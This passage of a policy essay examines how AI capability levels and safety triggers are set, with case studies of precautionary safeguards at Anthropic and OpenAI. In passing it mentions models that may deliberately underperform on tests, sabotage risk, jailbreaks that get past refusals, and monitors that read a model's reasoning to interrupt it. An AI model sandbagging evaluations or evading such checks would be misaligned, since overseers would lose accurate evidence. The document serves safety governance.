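With the same questions and a 90% pass mark, a researcher could award a level to every model or only to GPT-6.2 Astra, depending on the measure used. The more lenient measure makes false positives more likely if the level is supposed to promise reliability, while the stricter one makes false negatives more likely if the level is only supposed to record that a model *can* do something.

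The middle row isn't enough to calculate the last one. If the five best models' mistakes fell at random, an accuracy of 96.9% would give them about a 60% chance of getting 16 attempts right in a row. They do much better because their mistakes cluster on a few questions. To measure a model's reliability, testers have to repeat the test many times. As with the earlier 1% cap on misses, confirming a 99% success rate takes 299 tasks from the stated scope without a failure.

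A level needs the all-correct measure if it means "people can leave this model to do the work unsupervised", but not if it means "this system has produced important new mathematics", since one correct proof is enough for that. Requiring a model to be right every time could also withhold a "human-level" label from a model that is more reliable than the humans it is compared with. Individual volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but Kelly and colleagues did not test them on repeated attempts or on the variants. A person with an independent 9.2% chance of error on each attempt would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time.

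For a safeguard trigger, the tester should usually look for the best performance anyone can obtain, because an attacker can try again. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts may be dangerous, because it gives an attacker with 50 attempts about a 92% chance of at least one success. But a model that is right 99% of the time may be unfit for unsupervised work, because an employer who needs 50 successes in a row has only about a 61% chance of getting them.

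This argument holds only if the attacker can recognise a success and withstand the failures. Someone trying to break into a computer often learns at once whether an exploit has worked, but someone following instructions to make a pathogen might not discover a mistake for weeks. If a task has 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of being right and no way to catch an error, the whole task succeeds only 36% of the time. The tester should therefore measure the best result on the complete task, allowing as many attempts as a real attacker could make, instead of assuming that one good answer to one step is enough.

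A model's score also depends on its settings. GPT-6.2 Astra's all-correct score fell from 92.4% to 74.3% when Kelly and colleagues reduced its reasoning effort, so a level should specify the setting at which the model reached it. They also counted refusals as failures, which lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 from 67.4% to 63.0%. That is fair for a level about usefulness, because a user who gets a refusal gets no answer. A trigger test should use the most capable setting and should not treat a refusal as inability, since a jailbreak might get the model to answer.

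### When a late label misleads

A strict standard of evidence excludes false claims that a level has been reached, but it also delays true ones. Readers may take the missing level to mean that the ability doesn't exist, although, as the earlier worked example showed, a withheld level can be almost no evidence of that. A scale should therefore distinguish "not yet shown" from "shown to be absent", particularly if legislators read it.

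Lateness matters more when models improve quickly. In October 2025, The Decoder reported that the mathematician Terence Tao saw AI's most immediate value to mathematics in speeding up tedious tasks such as literature searches. That was a sensible description of the models at the time. Thirteen months later, Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and a university that had planned its courses around the older description would have had to replan them. Experts can be late by much more than a year. Most of the biosecurity forecasters described earlier were that late in predicting when AI would match a team of virologists.

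The education writer Stefan Bauschard made a similar argument about schools in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026), the day after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Bauschard judged that Astra had not been shown to be AGI and preferred "proto-AGI", but argued that a system can make the assumptions behind schooling obsolete before it satisfies every philosopher's definition. This is a good reason not to wait for the AGI label, but a weak reason to award it sooner. A head teacher deciding what homework to set needs to know whether a model can write the essay. A scale with more levels, each defined by a narrower claim that testers can confirm in weeks, would serve that teacher better than an early verdict on general intelligence.

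Publishing the probability beside the verdict would also help. Suppose a researcher reports a 70% chance that a model has reached a level but withholds the level under a 90% cutoff. A legislator who considers late preparation as bad as early preparation has a cutoff of 50%, and so can still act. If late preparation is three times as bad, the cutoff drops to 25%. A legislator who acts on the probability in this way is using the description as a trigger, and should look for evidence about the best performance obtainable from the model as well as its reliability.

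OpenAI made both kinds of claim when it launched Astra on September 3, 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. The company also formally found that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, a finding that had a written definition and consequences for the product. The AGI remark had neither, so the specialists who disputed it in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) had no stated standard to test it against.

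### Labels with contractual effects

A year earlier, a formal declaration of AGI could have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology under a long-standing term in the two companies' agreement, described in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is too vague to settle a dispute over money. The Information later reported that a 2023 agreement defined AGI financially, as systems able to generate the maximum profits due to the earliest investors, about $100 billion.

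Profit is easier to measure than general intelligence, but the two can diverge. A system that outperforms people at most work might earn little because competitors sell something just as good, and a much narrower system might earn $100 billion. A reader who took a declaration under that contract as a description of the technology could easily have been misled.

In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure, and OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI it made. Until AGI arrived, Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its cloud service Azure would keep exclusive access to OpenAI's API. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

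Under such terms, the usual reason for a strict standard largely disappears. If the panel confirms AGI a year too soon, Microsoft loses a year of exclusive rights. If it confirms AGI a year too late, OpenAI has to spend an extra year sharing or withholding what it could have sold elsewhere. One company's loss is roughly the other's gain, so the two errors cost about the same and the cutoff should be near 50%, similar to the standard courts apply to ordinary disputes over money. A 90% cutoff would protect Microsoft at OpenAI's expense.

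OpenAI also had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to resist, which makes an independent panel sensible. But the announced procedure began with a declaration by OpenAI, so the panel could reject a premature declaration but could not correct a delay.

These terms no longer apply. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) published on April 27, Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from this phrase that the AGI clause is dead. When reporters asked Brockman in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras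 Tour* (2026). Because OpenAI could now use the label with fewer consequences, it deserves less weight as evidence.

Another contract may still depend on a capability. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion in OpenAI at once and up to $35 billion later. GeekWire's *Filings* reports that Amazon must pay the second sum within five business days if OpenAI reaches a milestone that is withheld from the public documents. OpenAI's planned stock-market listing would also require Amazon to pay. While the companies were negotiating, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that the milestone might be AGI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". That seems to rule out a clause like Microsoft's, but not a payment due when OpenAI reaches AGI, so the milestone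 remains unknown.

If Amazon's obligation depends on a capability, the cost of a late verdict depends on the date. A month's delay in 2027 would postpone the money by a month, but the same delay at the end of 2028 could lose OpenAI the whole $35 billion, because the obligation expires on December 31, 2028. The evidence needed to describe the model would be the same on both dates, even though withholding the label could cost far more on the later one.

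People who attach money or legal duties to a level should therefore write their own test and set their own cutoff, instead of borrowing a verdict reached for another purpose. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the Riemann hypothesis, already does this. 科学网 reports that the institute's rules require formal publication and at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance before it considers an award. The Lean community confirmed the proof in a day, so mathematicians can start using the theorem while the institute decides whether to award the prize.

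## Deciding whether to act when a hazard cannot be ruled out

A safety officer who leaves safeguards off while test results are inconclusive is making a decision that could lead to harm, unlike the Clay institute, which can take two years to judge a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without harming anyone. One option is a *rule-out standard*, under which safeguards apply in the meantime unless the developer can show that the model lacks the capability.

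### How a rule-out standard moves the burden of proof

Anthropic's May 2025 policy required the company to show that a new model was "sufficiently far below" each threshold. If it couldn't, the policy stated, "we will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". A footnote warned that the company could spend a substantial period treating models this way when they were not demonstrably close to the threshold, because it still couldn't rule out that they had passed it.

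To make the required case, Anthropic had to map the most likely and most consequential threats and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the skills those threats require. It had to test versions without safety training, using the resources a realistic attacker would have. It also had to forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next round of tests.

The burden of proof matters most when tests are weak. In the earlier worked example, the test has $d' = 2$ and a fifth of all models are capable. If "shown" means a probability above 95% and "ruled out" means a probability below 5%, about half of all models, including 84% of the capable ones, fall between the two. If safeguards apply only after the developer shows the capability, 88% of capable models run without them. If safeguards apply until the developer rules the capability out, about 4% of capable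 models run without them, but 41% of the models that lack the capability get safeguards they don't need.

A worthless test leaves every model at 20%, so a rule that waits for proof never activates safeguards and a rule-out standard always does. A developer that dislikes safeguards therefore has a reason to improve its tests under a rule-out standard and to neglect them under a rule that waits for proof. This is a good argument for putting the burden on the developer, which has the model and can test it most cheaply. But the developer also gains from a test that makes the model look weaker than it is, so the requirement to test like a realistic attacker is very important.

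Ruling out a capability can take a different kind of test from proving it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that some evaluations can help rule out a threshold, although a model that passes them hasn't necessarily reached it. Suppose 99% of models with a capability would pass an easy test, as would half of those without it. If a model had a 20% chance of having the capability before the test, failing would lower that chance to 0.5%, while passing would raise it only to 33%. Anthropic's 2025 policy used a test of this kind for automated AI research. A model that couldn't do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours was too weak to have reached either of the research thresholds.

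Developers' current rules on inconclusive results are looser than Anthropic's 2025 rule. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also reports that it has treated models as past a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence, but it gives this as an example of a safety margin and doesn't promise to do the same every time. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research. This list of options doesn't specify whether safeguards apply during that research, although OpenAI commits to starting work on them once a model seems likely to cross a threshold.

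Anthropic has dropped the "act as though" clause from its policy, so an unconvincing case for safety no longer leads automatically to a particular set of safeguards. The developer still has to make that case, and version 3.4 of the policy recommends that the argument be strong. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's own risk assessment is adequate, and Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

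In February 2026, two weeks before replacing its old policy, Anthropic judged that its newest model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. But it said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore did not declare that the model had crossed the policy's threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to the one that crossing the threshold would have required.

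Google DeepMind applies some safety and security measures before a model reaches a critical level, as part of its normal development process. This lowers the stakes of an inconclusive result, but somebody still has to decide when the evidence justifies the company's most rigorous measures.

### The argument for precautionary activation

*Precautionary activation* means switching on safeguards because nobody can rule a capability out, before anyone has shown that the model has it. The usual argument for it has four premises:

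1. A miss may cause harm that nobody can undo.
2. The developer can undo an unnecessary activation.
3. Tests cannot yet settle whether the model has the capability.
4. Waiting for better tests without safeguards exposes people to the hazard.

When a developer cannot rule out a hazard, it should activate the safeguards, keep testing, and remove them if they turn out to be unnecessary. Anthropic reasoned roughly this way when it first activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. It had not determined that the model needed them, and it reserved the right to remove or adjust them later. It also wanted to practise running the protections before it needed them, which is useful even if the activation was a false alarm.

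If people could repair the harm from a missed hazard, the case for acting early would be weaker, though it might still hold. A developer that discovered a wave of spam could block the senders and compensate the victims, so it would only have to weigh the harm from a few weeks of spam against the burden of the safeguard. Under OpenAI's framework, a capability is tracked only if the harm would be immediate or could not feasibly be remedied.

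If the developer couldn't turn the safeguard off after activating it, it would be making a permanent decision on evidence that the next test might change. A safeguard can also become permanent when it is technically possible to remove. A manager who removes a filter will take the blame if an attack follows, and may prefer to leave it on. In that case the developer should count the filter's drawbacks for as long as it is likely to stay on, not just until the next test.

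Temporary safeguards make sense only if no test can settle whether the hazard is real today, but one will be able to later. If a decisive test already exists, the developer should run it. If no test will ever settle the question, the developer has to justify the safeguards as permanent.

Waiting is harmless if, in the meantime, nobody can use the model, steal it or be hurt by what it does. The developer can then keep the model isolated and finish testing before building anything else. Waiting also exposes people to little extra danger if attackers already have an equally capable model.

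A short calculation shows how these premises interact. Suppose a safeguard costs $c$ a month to run, plus a one-off cost $F$ that the developer can't recover by switching it off again. If the model is capable, the safeguard prevents a loss of $\ell$ a month. A decisive test will take $t$ months. Activating now costs $F + ct$ over that period. Waiting costs $\ell t + F$ if the model turns out to be capable, and nothing if it doesn't. Activating now is cheaper when the probability of the capability satisfies

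$$q > \frac{F + ct}{F + \ell t}$$

With $c = 10$, $\ell = 100$ and no one-off cost, the cutoff is 10% however long the test takes. With a one-off cost of 50, the cutoff is 70% if the test takes a week, 40% if it takes a month, and about 14% if it takes a year. An officer who puts the probability at 30% should therefore wait for the result if it is due in a week, but act now if it is a year away.

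The conclusion doesn't follow from the four premises, because all four could be true of a model with a one-in-a-billion chance of being dangerous. The argument also needs a premise that the capability is likely enough to justify the burden of precautions, and most of the dispute about precaution is over that premise.

### The precautionary principle and its critics

Environmental law has dealt with this problem for longer. The best-known version of the *precautionary principle* is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the United Nations' 1992 Earth Summit. The declaration holds that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental activists went further in the Wingspread Statement, which calls for precautions whenever an activity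 threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

The Rio version of the precautionary principle only stops people from using uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing. The Wingspread version is much closer to a rule-out standard, although for AI such a standard normally covers only capabilities named in advance.

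The most influential objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, made by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that they give no guidance, not that they are too cautious. Precautions create risks too. A regulator that delays a new drug protects some patients from side effects but leaves others untreated, so a principle that forbids any step that might cause serious harm forbids both approving the drug and delaying it. Sunstein argues that people overlook this because they focus on vivid dangers and on losses relative to the status quo, and neglect the less visible dangers on the other side.

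The objection applies to AI safeguards. Limits on a model's hacking skills also hinder defenders, so a rule against doing anything that might contribute to a serious cyberattack would forbid OpenAI from offering those skills and also from withholding them.

One reply is that some mistakes are easier to correct than others. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the development of wild land. They showed that when a step is irreversible and better information is coming, being able to decide later has a value of its own, even for someone who is not averse to risk. Economists call this *option value*.

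Suppose a developer is considering whether to publish a model's weights, which nobody can recall afterwards. Publication brings a benefit of 10 if the model is harmless and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous, and the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that it is dangerous. Publishing now has an expected value of $0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 100 = 4.5$, so it is better than never publishing. But if a decisive test will take a month, and the delay reduces the benefit from 10 to 9, the developer can wait and publish only if the model is harmless. Waiting has an expected value of $0.95 \times 9 = 8.55$, about 4 more than publishing now.

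The month's delay would have option value only if it brought new evidence. Otherwise, the developer would lose part of the benefit and gain nothing. OpenAI made better use of a delay in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and used smaller runs to gather evidence about how its models behaved.

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein later drew on this idea of option value to defend a narrower precautionary principle for irreversible harm. But Sunstein also pointed out that precautions can themselves be irreversible, since they involve sunk costs ($F$ in the formula above). Option value favours whichever choice leaves more ways to correct a mistake, which isn't always the one that looks safer. It therefore supports a filter that the developer can switch off next month much more strongly than it supports a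 two-year redesign.

### When the trigger always fires

A rule that preventing a catastrophe justifies any sacrifice would trigger the safeguards for every model, however weak. Some people would reject the whole calculation in favor of such a rule, which amounts to letting $L$ grow without limit in the formula $p^* = C/(eL)$, so that the cutoff falls to zero. No test can reduce the probability of a capability to exactly zero, so every model would be above that cutoff.

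The worked example shows how quickly a trigger approaches that point:

| Cost of a miss : cost of a false alarm | Models without the capability that get safeguards | Probability of the capability after an activation |
|---|---|---|
| 99 : 1 | 73% | 25.5% |
| 1,000 : 1 | 96% | 20.6% |
| 10,000 : 1 | 99.8% | 20.0% |

The probability was 20% before the test. At a ratio of 10,000 to 1, an activation therefore provides almost no information about the model, and the developer could have saved the money it spent on testing.

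Treating a catastrophe as an infinite loss also makes it impossible to choose between safeguards, because a filter that stops 99% of attacks leaves the same infinite expected loss as one that stops 1%. The philosopher Neil Manson described a related problem in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002). Anyone who demands a precaution because a catastrophe is merely possible must also accept the objection that the precaution itself might cause one. In AI, many people already worry that a pause by a careful developer would give a careless one the lead. If a rule assigns infinite loss to the catastrophe a pause might prevent and to the one it might cause, it both requires and forbids the pause.

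A trigger that always fires can be reasonable. If a safeguard imposes little burden and most new models are probably dangerous without it, the developer should apply it to all of them by default. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a Bloomberg news brief, that the company was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk. This is a reasonable way to prepare when each model is likely to be stronger than the last. Developers can then focus their tests on whether a model reaches the next threshold, which is still uncertain. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, whenever the company upgraded a model to ASL-3, it also had to check that the model didn't need ASL-4.

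In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tries to define when it makes sense to plan only for the worst case. He borrows three conditions from John Rawls: the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, cares little about the extra gains from taking the risk, and faces an outcome it could not accept. Gardiner adds that the bad outcome must be a realistic prospect. A developer might meet these conditions when deciding whether to filter questions about making smallpox, because it gives up very little by refusing to answer. The developer wouldn't meet them when deciding whether to withhold a model that could speed up medical research, because the gains from releasing it matter a great deal.

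### Limits that keep precaution usable

Most defenses of the precautionary principle add limits like Gardiner's. The European Commission's 2000 guidance requires regulators to identify a potential harm and evaluate the science before they invoke it. Their measures must be proportionate and open to revision as evidence arrives.

The easiest limit to apply to an AI trigger is that somebody must name the threat. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can describe a plausible path from the capability to severe harm, measure progress along that path, and explain why existing tools couldn't produce the same outcome. But a list of named threats omits any that nobody has thought of. Anthropic tried to cover these in its 2025 policy by requiring a convincing case that no untested threat carried a substantial share of the risk. OpenAI keeps a second list of capabilities that it studies but hasn't yet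 given full thresholds.

A minimum level of evidence is harder to define. A developer could decide to ignore any probability below 1%, but would then be implicitly assuming a limit on how bad a hazard can be. The $10 million safeguard in the earlier example had a 1% cutoff because the expected loss was $2 billion. With Righetti's figure of $100 billion, the cutoff would be 0.02%.

A better rule would set a minimum for the *kind* of evidence. The developer should have to point to something about this model that would be less likely if the model were harmless, such as a sudden jump in its score on laboratory troubleshooting. Imagining a disaster doesn't count, because people can imagine one equally well for any model. Anthropic's 2025 policy applied a rough version of this filter to testing. A model needed a full assessment only if it was notably more capable than the last one assessed, which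 usually meant a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements in technique. If there is no evidence because nobody has looked, the developer should order a test rather than declare the model safe.

The response should also depend on the probability that the model has the dangerous capability. Suppose the expected loss if it does is 1,000. Closer monitoring costs 1 and prevents 200 of that loss, so the developer should start monitoring at a probability of 0.5%. Postponing the release costs a further 300 and prevents a further 500, so it is worthwhile only above 60%. At 5%, the developer should monitor the model without postponing its release. Anthropic's current policy adjusts the burden of proof in a similar way. For the risk that an AI system sabotages its developer's work, a fairly simple argument may be enough while the danger is only plausible,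 but it has to become more elaborate as the danger gets harder to rule out.

### What to do with an inconclusive result

A developer should settle the procedure in advance, because a team that sees a worrying result just before a launch will find reasons to disagree about the rules. The following steps combine the calculations above with parts of what Anthropic and OpenAI have done.

1. The head of testing writes down the threat, the threshold and a range for the probability, such as 2% to 15%. The note explains why the result is inconclusive. If the model may have deliberately done badly, the range should use a cautious upper estimate of what it could have scored, as OpenAI's framework allows.

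2. The safety officer compares the range with the cutoff for each available response. If the whole range is above the cutoff, the officer activates that response. If the whole range is below it, the officer doesn't. If the cutoff falls inside the range, the officer activates the response until the next test, provided that the developer can cheaply reverse it.

3. The safety officer can activate safeguards alone, but only the chief executive can overrule the officer and leave them off, with written reasons that go to the board. At Anthropic under the 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together, and had to inform the board before they deployed a model. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. Both arrangements give a large say to people who also answer for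 revenue, so it makes sense to ask more of them when they choose the riskier option.

4. The measures that start at once are ones that the developer has already built and that address the named threat. Anthropic's 2025 list of interim measures included blocking some answers, using a weaker model for one subject, making automated monitoring more sensitive, and moving the weights to an isolated network. Among measures that were safe enough, the company undertook to choose whichever changed the customer's experience least. Steps that nobody can reverse, such as publishing the weights, wait for the next result. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a response of this kind to an inconclusive result. The company paused internal work with the model that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, monitored every use of it as an agent, and let the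 rest continue.

5. The head of testing orders the test that is most likely to change the decision. To bring a probability of 10% down to 1%, a clean result has to cut the odds elevenfold. A test that misses more than one capable model in eleven can't do that, even if it never flags a harmless one. If the available tests all miss more than that, the developer needs a slower and more expensive kind, such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to draw the capability out. OpenAI arranged tests with government agencies and independent safety organisations, and OpenAI reached a firm verdict 25 days after its first announcement.

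6. The officer sets a date for the decision. Anthropic's 2025 policy aimed to finish testing and decide within about a month. If the new result is also inconclusive, the officer can renew the safeguards, but must recalculate the cutoff with the cost of keeping them on indefinitely, because by then there is less reason to expect that another month will settle the matter.

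## How precautionary activations have turned out since 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI have both activated stronger safeguards for models that they could not show to be dangerous. OpenAI learned within a month whether one of these models, Astra, needed the safeguards. Anthropic still has no clear answer for Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic partly made this decision before it had the test results. It had judged that its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, didn't need ASL-3 protections because it was far enough below the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but that model had improved on some weapons-related tasks. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to put the protections on its next most advanced model even if it hadn't yet determined they were necessary.

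Opus 4 was clearly better than its predecessor at some of those tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard".

One test came close to the threshold but was inconclusive. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives an average score of 25% for people who had only the internet and 63% for people who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The second score is 2.53 times the first, below Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold of 2.8 times. Reaching the threshold would have required a score of 70%, which is well within the 13-point margin that Anthropic reports around the 63%. Every plan also contained critical failures, so even a score above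 the threshold would have left some doubt.

Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model from the same generation, raised scores by a factor of only 1.7, and Anthropic kept it under the lighter ASL-2 protections.

For Opus 4, the company added classifiers that at first covered only biological weapons, paid people to report jailbreaks, and monitored black markets for them. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights. One limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them, so a thief would need a long time to copy such large files.

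Anthropic had reserved the right to remove these protections if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold, but it never reported such a finding. By February 2026, Anthropic required ASL-3 for any model at least as generally capable as Opus 4, and used automated tests to make the comparison. It kept the expensive planning trial for weaker models that might qualify for ASL-2, so it did not repeat the trial on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. Skipping the trial is a reasonable way to save money when a frontier model will get the safeguards anyway, but it also means Anthropic stopped running one of the few tests that could have shown the safeguards to be unnecessary.

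In the same report, Anthropic acknowledged "significant uncertainty" about how much risk Opus 4 and its successors posed. The company did not know how skilled an attacker would be. Experts disagreed about how much tacit knowledge matters, the practical skill that people learn in the lab and can't easily get from text. Because asking volunteers to make a weapon would be unethical, every test used a harmless substitute.

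### The wet-lab trial

Active Site's trial of 153 novices, described earlier, measured practical skill directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They received no protocol and had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Half could use the leading models of the time, including Opus 4, with the safety classifiers off, so the trial tested what the models could do without those filters.

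The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that carries a fluorescent protein. AI did not raise the share of people who completed all three.

The models may still have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

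The trial couldn't produce a more precise estimate because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success and a 36% chance of detecting a doubling.

With these figures and the usual 5% chance of a positive result when there is no effect, a negative result cuts the odds of a tripling by a factor of about 3.5 (0.95/0.27), but the odds of a doubling by only about 1.5 (0.95/0.64). A safety officer who started at a probability of 20% should end at about 7% if the danger is a tripling, or 14% if it is a doubling. Both are well above the cutoffs of 0.02% to 2% calculated earlier for a filter that costs $100 million a year. On those numbers, the officer should keep the filter on even after a trial that found no significant effect.

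The trial may overstate the danger because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as an attacker would. It may also understate the danger, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and a more practised user might have got better help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a second study from the same month, found a much larger effect on a different kind of work. In it, access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. Both results could be right if the models are better at telling a novice what to do than at helping the novice do it. Whether that amounts to significant help with a weapon depends on how much tacit knowledge matters, which the experts already disagreed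 about.

In February 2026, Anthropic described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. It had supported an unnamed "extensive wet-lab trial" and still found the evidence ambiguous, especially because stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. The trial may have been Active Site's, since the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund that one.

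The timing supports Anthropic's complaint. One of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), counted four frontier models launched during the trial. Hong and colleagues published on February 18, 2026, six months after the last session, when Opus 4.6 was already out. But Parry and colleagues found that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the study's results and one another's forecasts.

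### ChatGPT agent and biology

OpenAI made a similar decision on July 17, 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run software for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) classifies the launch as High in biology and chemistry, and OpenAI activated the safeguards for that level. OpenAI called the decision precautionary, writing that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is how it defines High.

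The test results were mixed. The biosecurity group SecureBio found the agent about as capable as OpenAI's earlier o3 model, except on tasks that required it to gather information from many sources. On ten very hard questions of that kind, the agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually gets wrong, so the comparison probably overstated the agent's advantage. Seven outside experts rated the agent's biological knowledge close to a specialist's, but they also found mistakes that could delay a moderately experienced person by months.

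OpenAI based its decision on accumulated small improvements. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and it reasoned that several steps could take a model past the threshold even if each one looked minor. This is a good defence against the gradual build-up of risk described earlier, but it makes the classification hard to reverse, because no single result had put the agent above the threshold and so OpenAI had no obvious result to recheck.

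The classification soon became routine. OpenAI used almost the same words for GPT-5 in August 2025. By February 2026 it was treating its recent models as High in biology, but it still had not reported definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent had crossed the threshold.

### The first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, followed on February 5, 2026. OpenAI had built its cybersecurity tests mainly to rule a capability out. It studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose a benchmark for each skill and set a minimum score, which it called a canary threshold. Passing all three doesn't prove that a model has High capability.

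GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company could not be certain the model had High capabilities but could not rule them out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling it the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

The model improved most in simulated attacks on computer networks, completing 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI counts a scenario as complete if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, a best-case measure that suits a safeguard trigger.

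On the consistency benchmark, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had previously judged not consistent enough for High, scored 87%. If this benchmark made the difference, the two verdicts rested on a gap equivalent to about one of the 34 challenges, which could easily be chance.

Outside tests gave less reason for concern. The security firm Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in a separate test of multi-stage attacks. In the firm's three other categories, it did no better than GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older general-purpose model, although Irregular ran the two models with different software. A developer that required proof would have left the safeguards off, but OpenAI applied something much closer to a rule-out standard and switched them on.

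The safeguards were fairly light. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for harmful actions, monitored conversations in two stages, and tracked suspicious behaviour by account. Logged-in users kept access to the model's advanced cybersecurity skills by default, but those who used the riskier ones often had to verify their identity.

OpenAI's later models were much stronger, and in August 2026 the company reported that it had assessed models up to GPT-5.6 Sol as High. This suggests that OpenAI activated the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex at most a few months too soon, but it doesn't show that this model had High capability.

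### Astra

On the evening of August 6, 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra. It announced this the next day. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

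Astra was not yet on sale, so OpenAI aimed its first measures at the immediate dangers that someone might steal the model or that it might do damage during training and testing. Besides the partial pause in internal work and the monitoring described earlier, OpenAI encrypted and further protected the weights and restricted the model's access to networks and tools. Monitors read the model's written reasoning and could call in security staff to interrupt the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes a White House official who confirmed that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

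OpenAI then looked for better evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. V8 is the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra took control of the program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote far less text.

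The expert assessments were closer to what the threshold describes. Astra built an attack on a hardened browser. When the browser opened a web file, the attack ran Astra's commands on the computer itself. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

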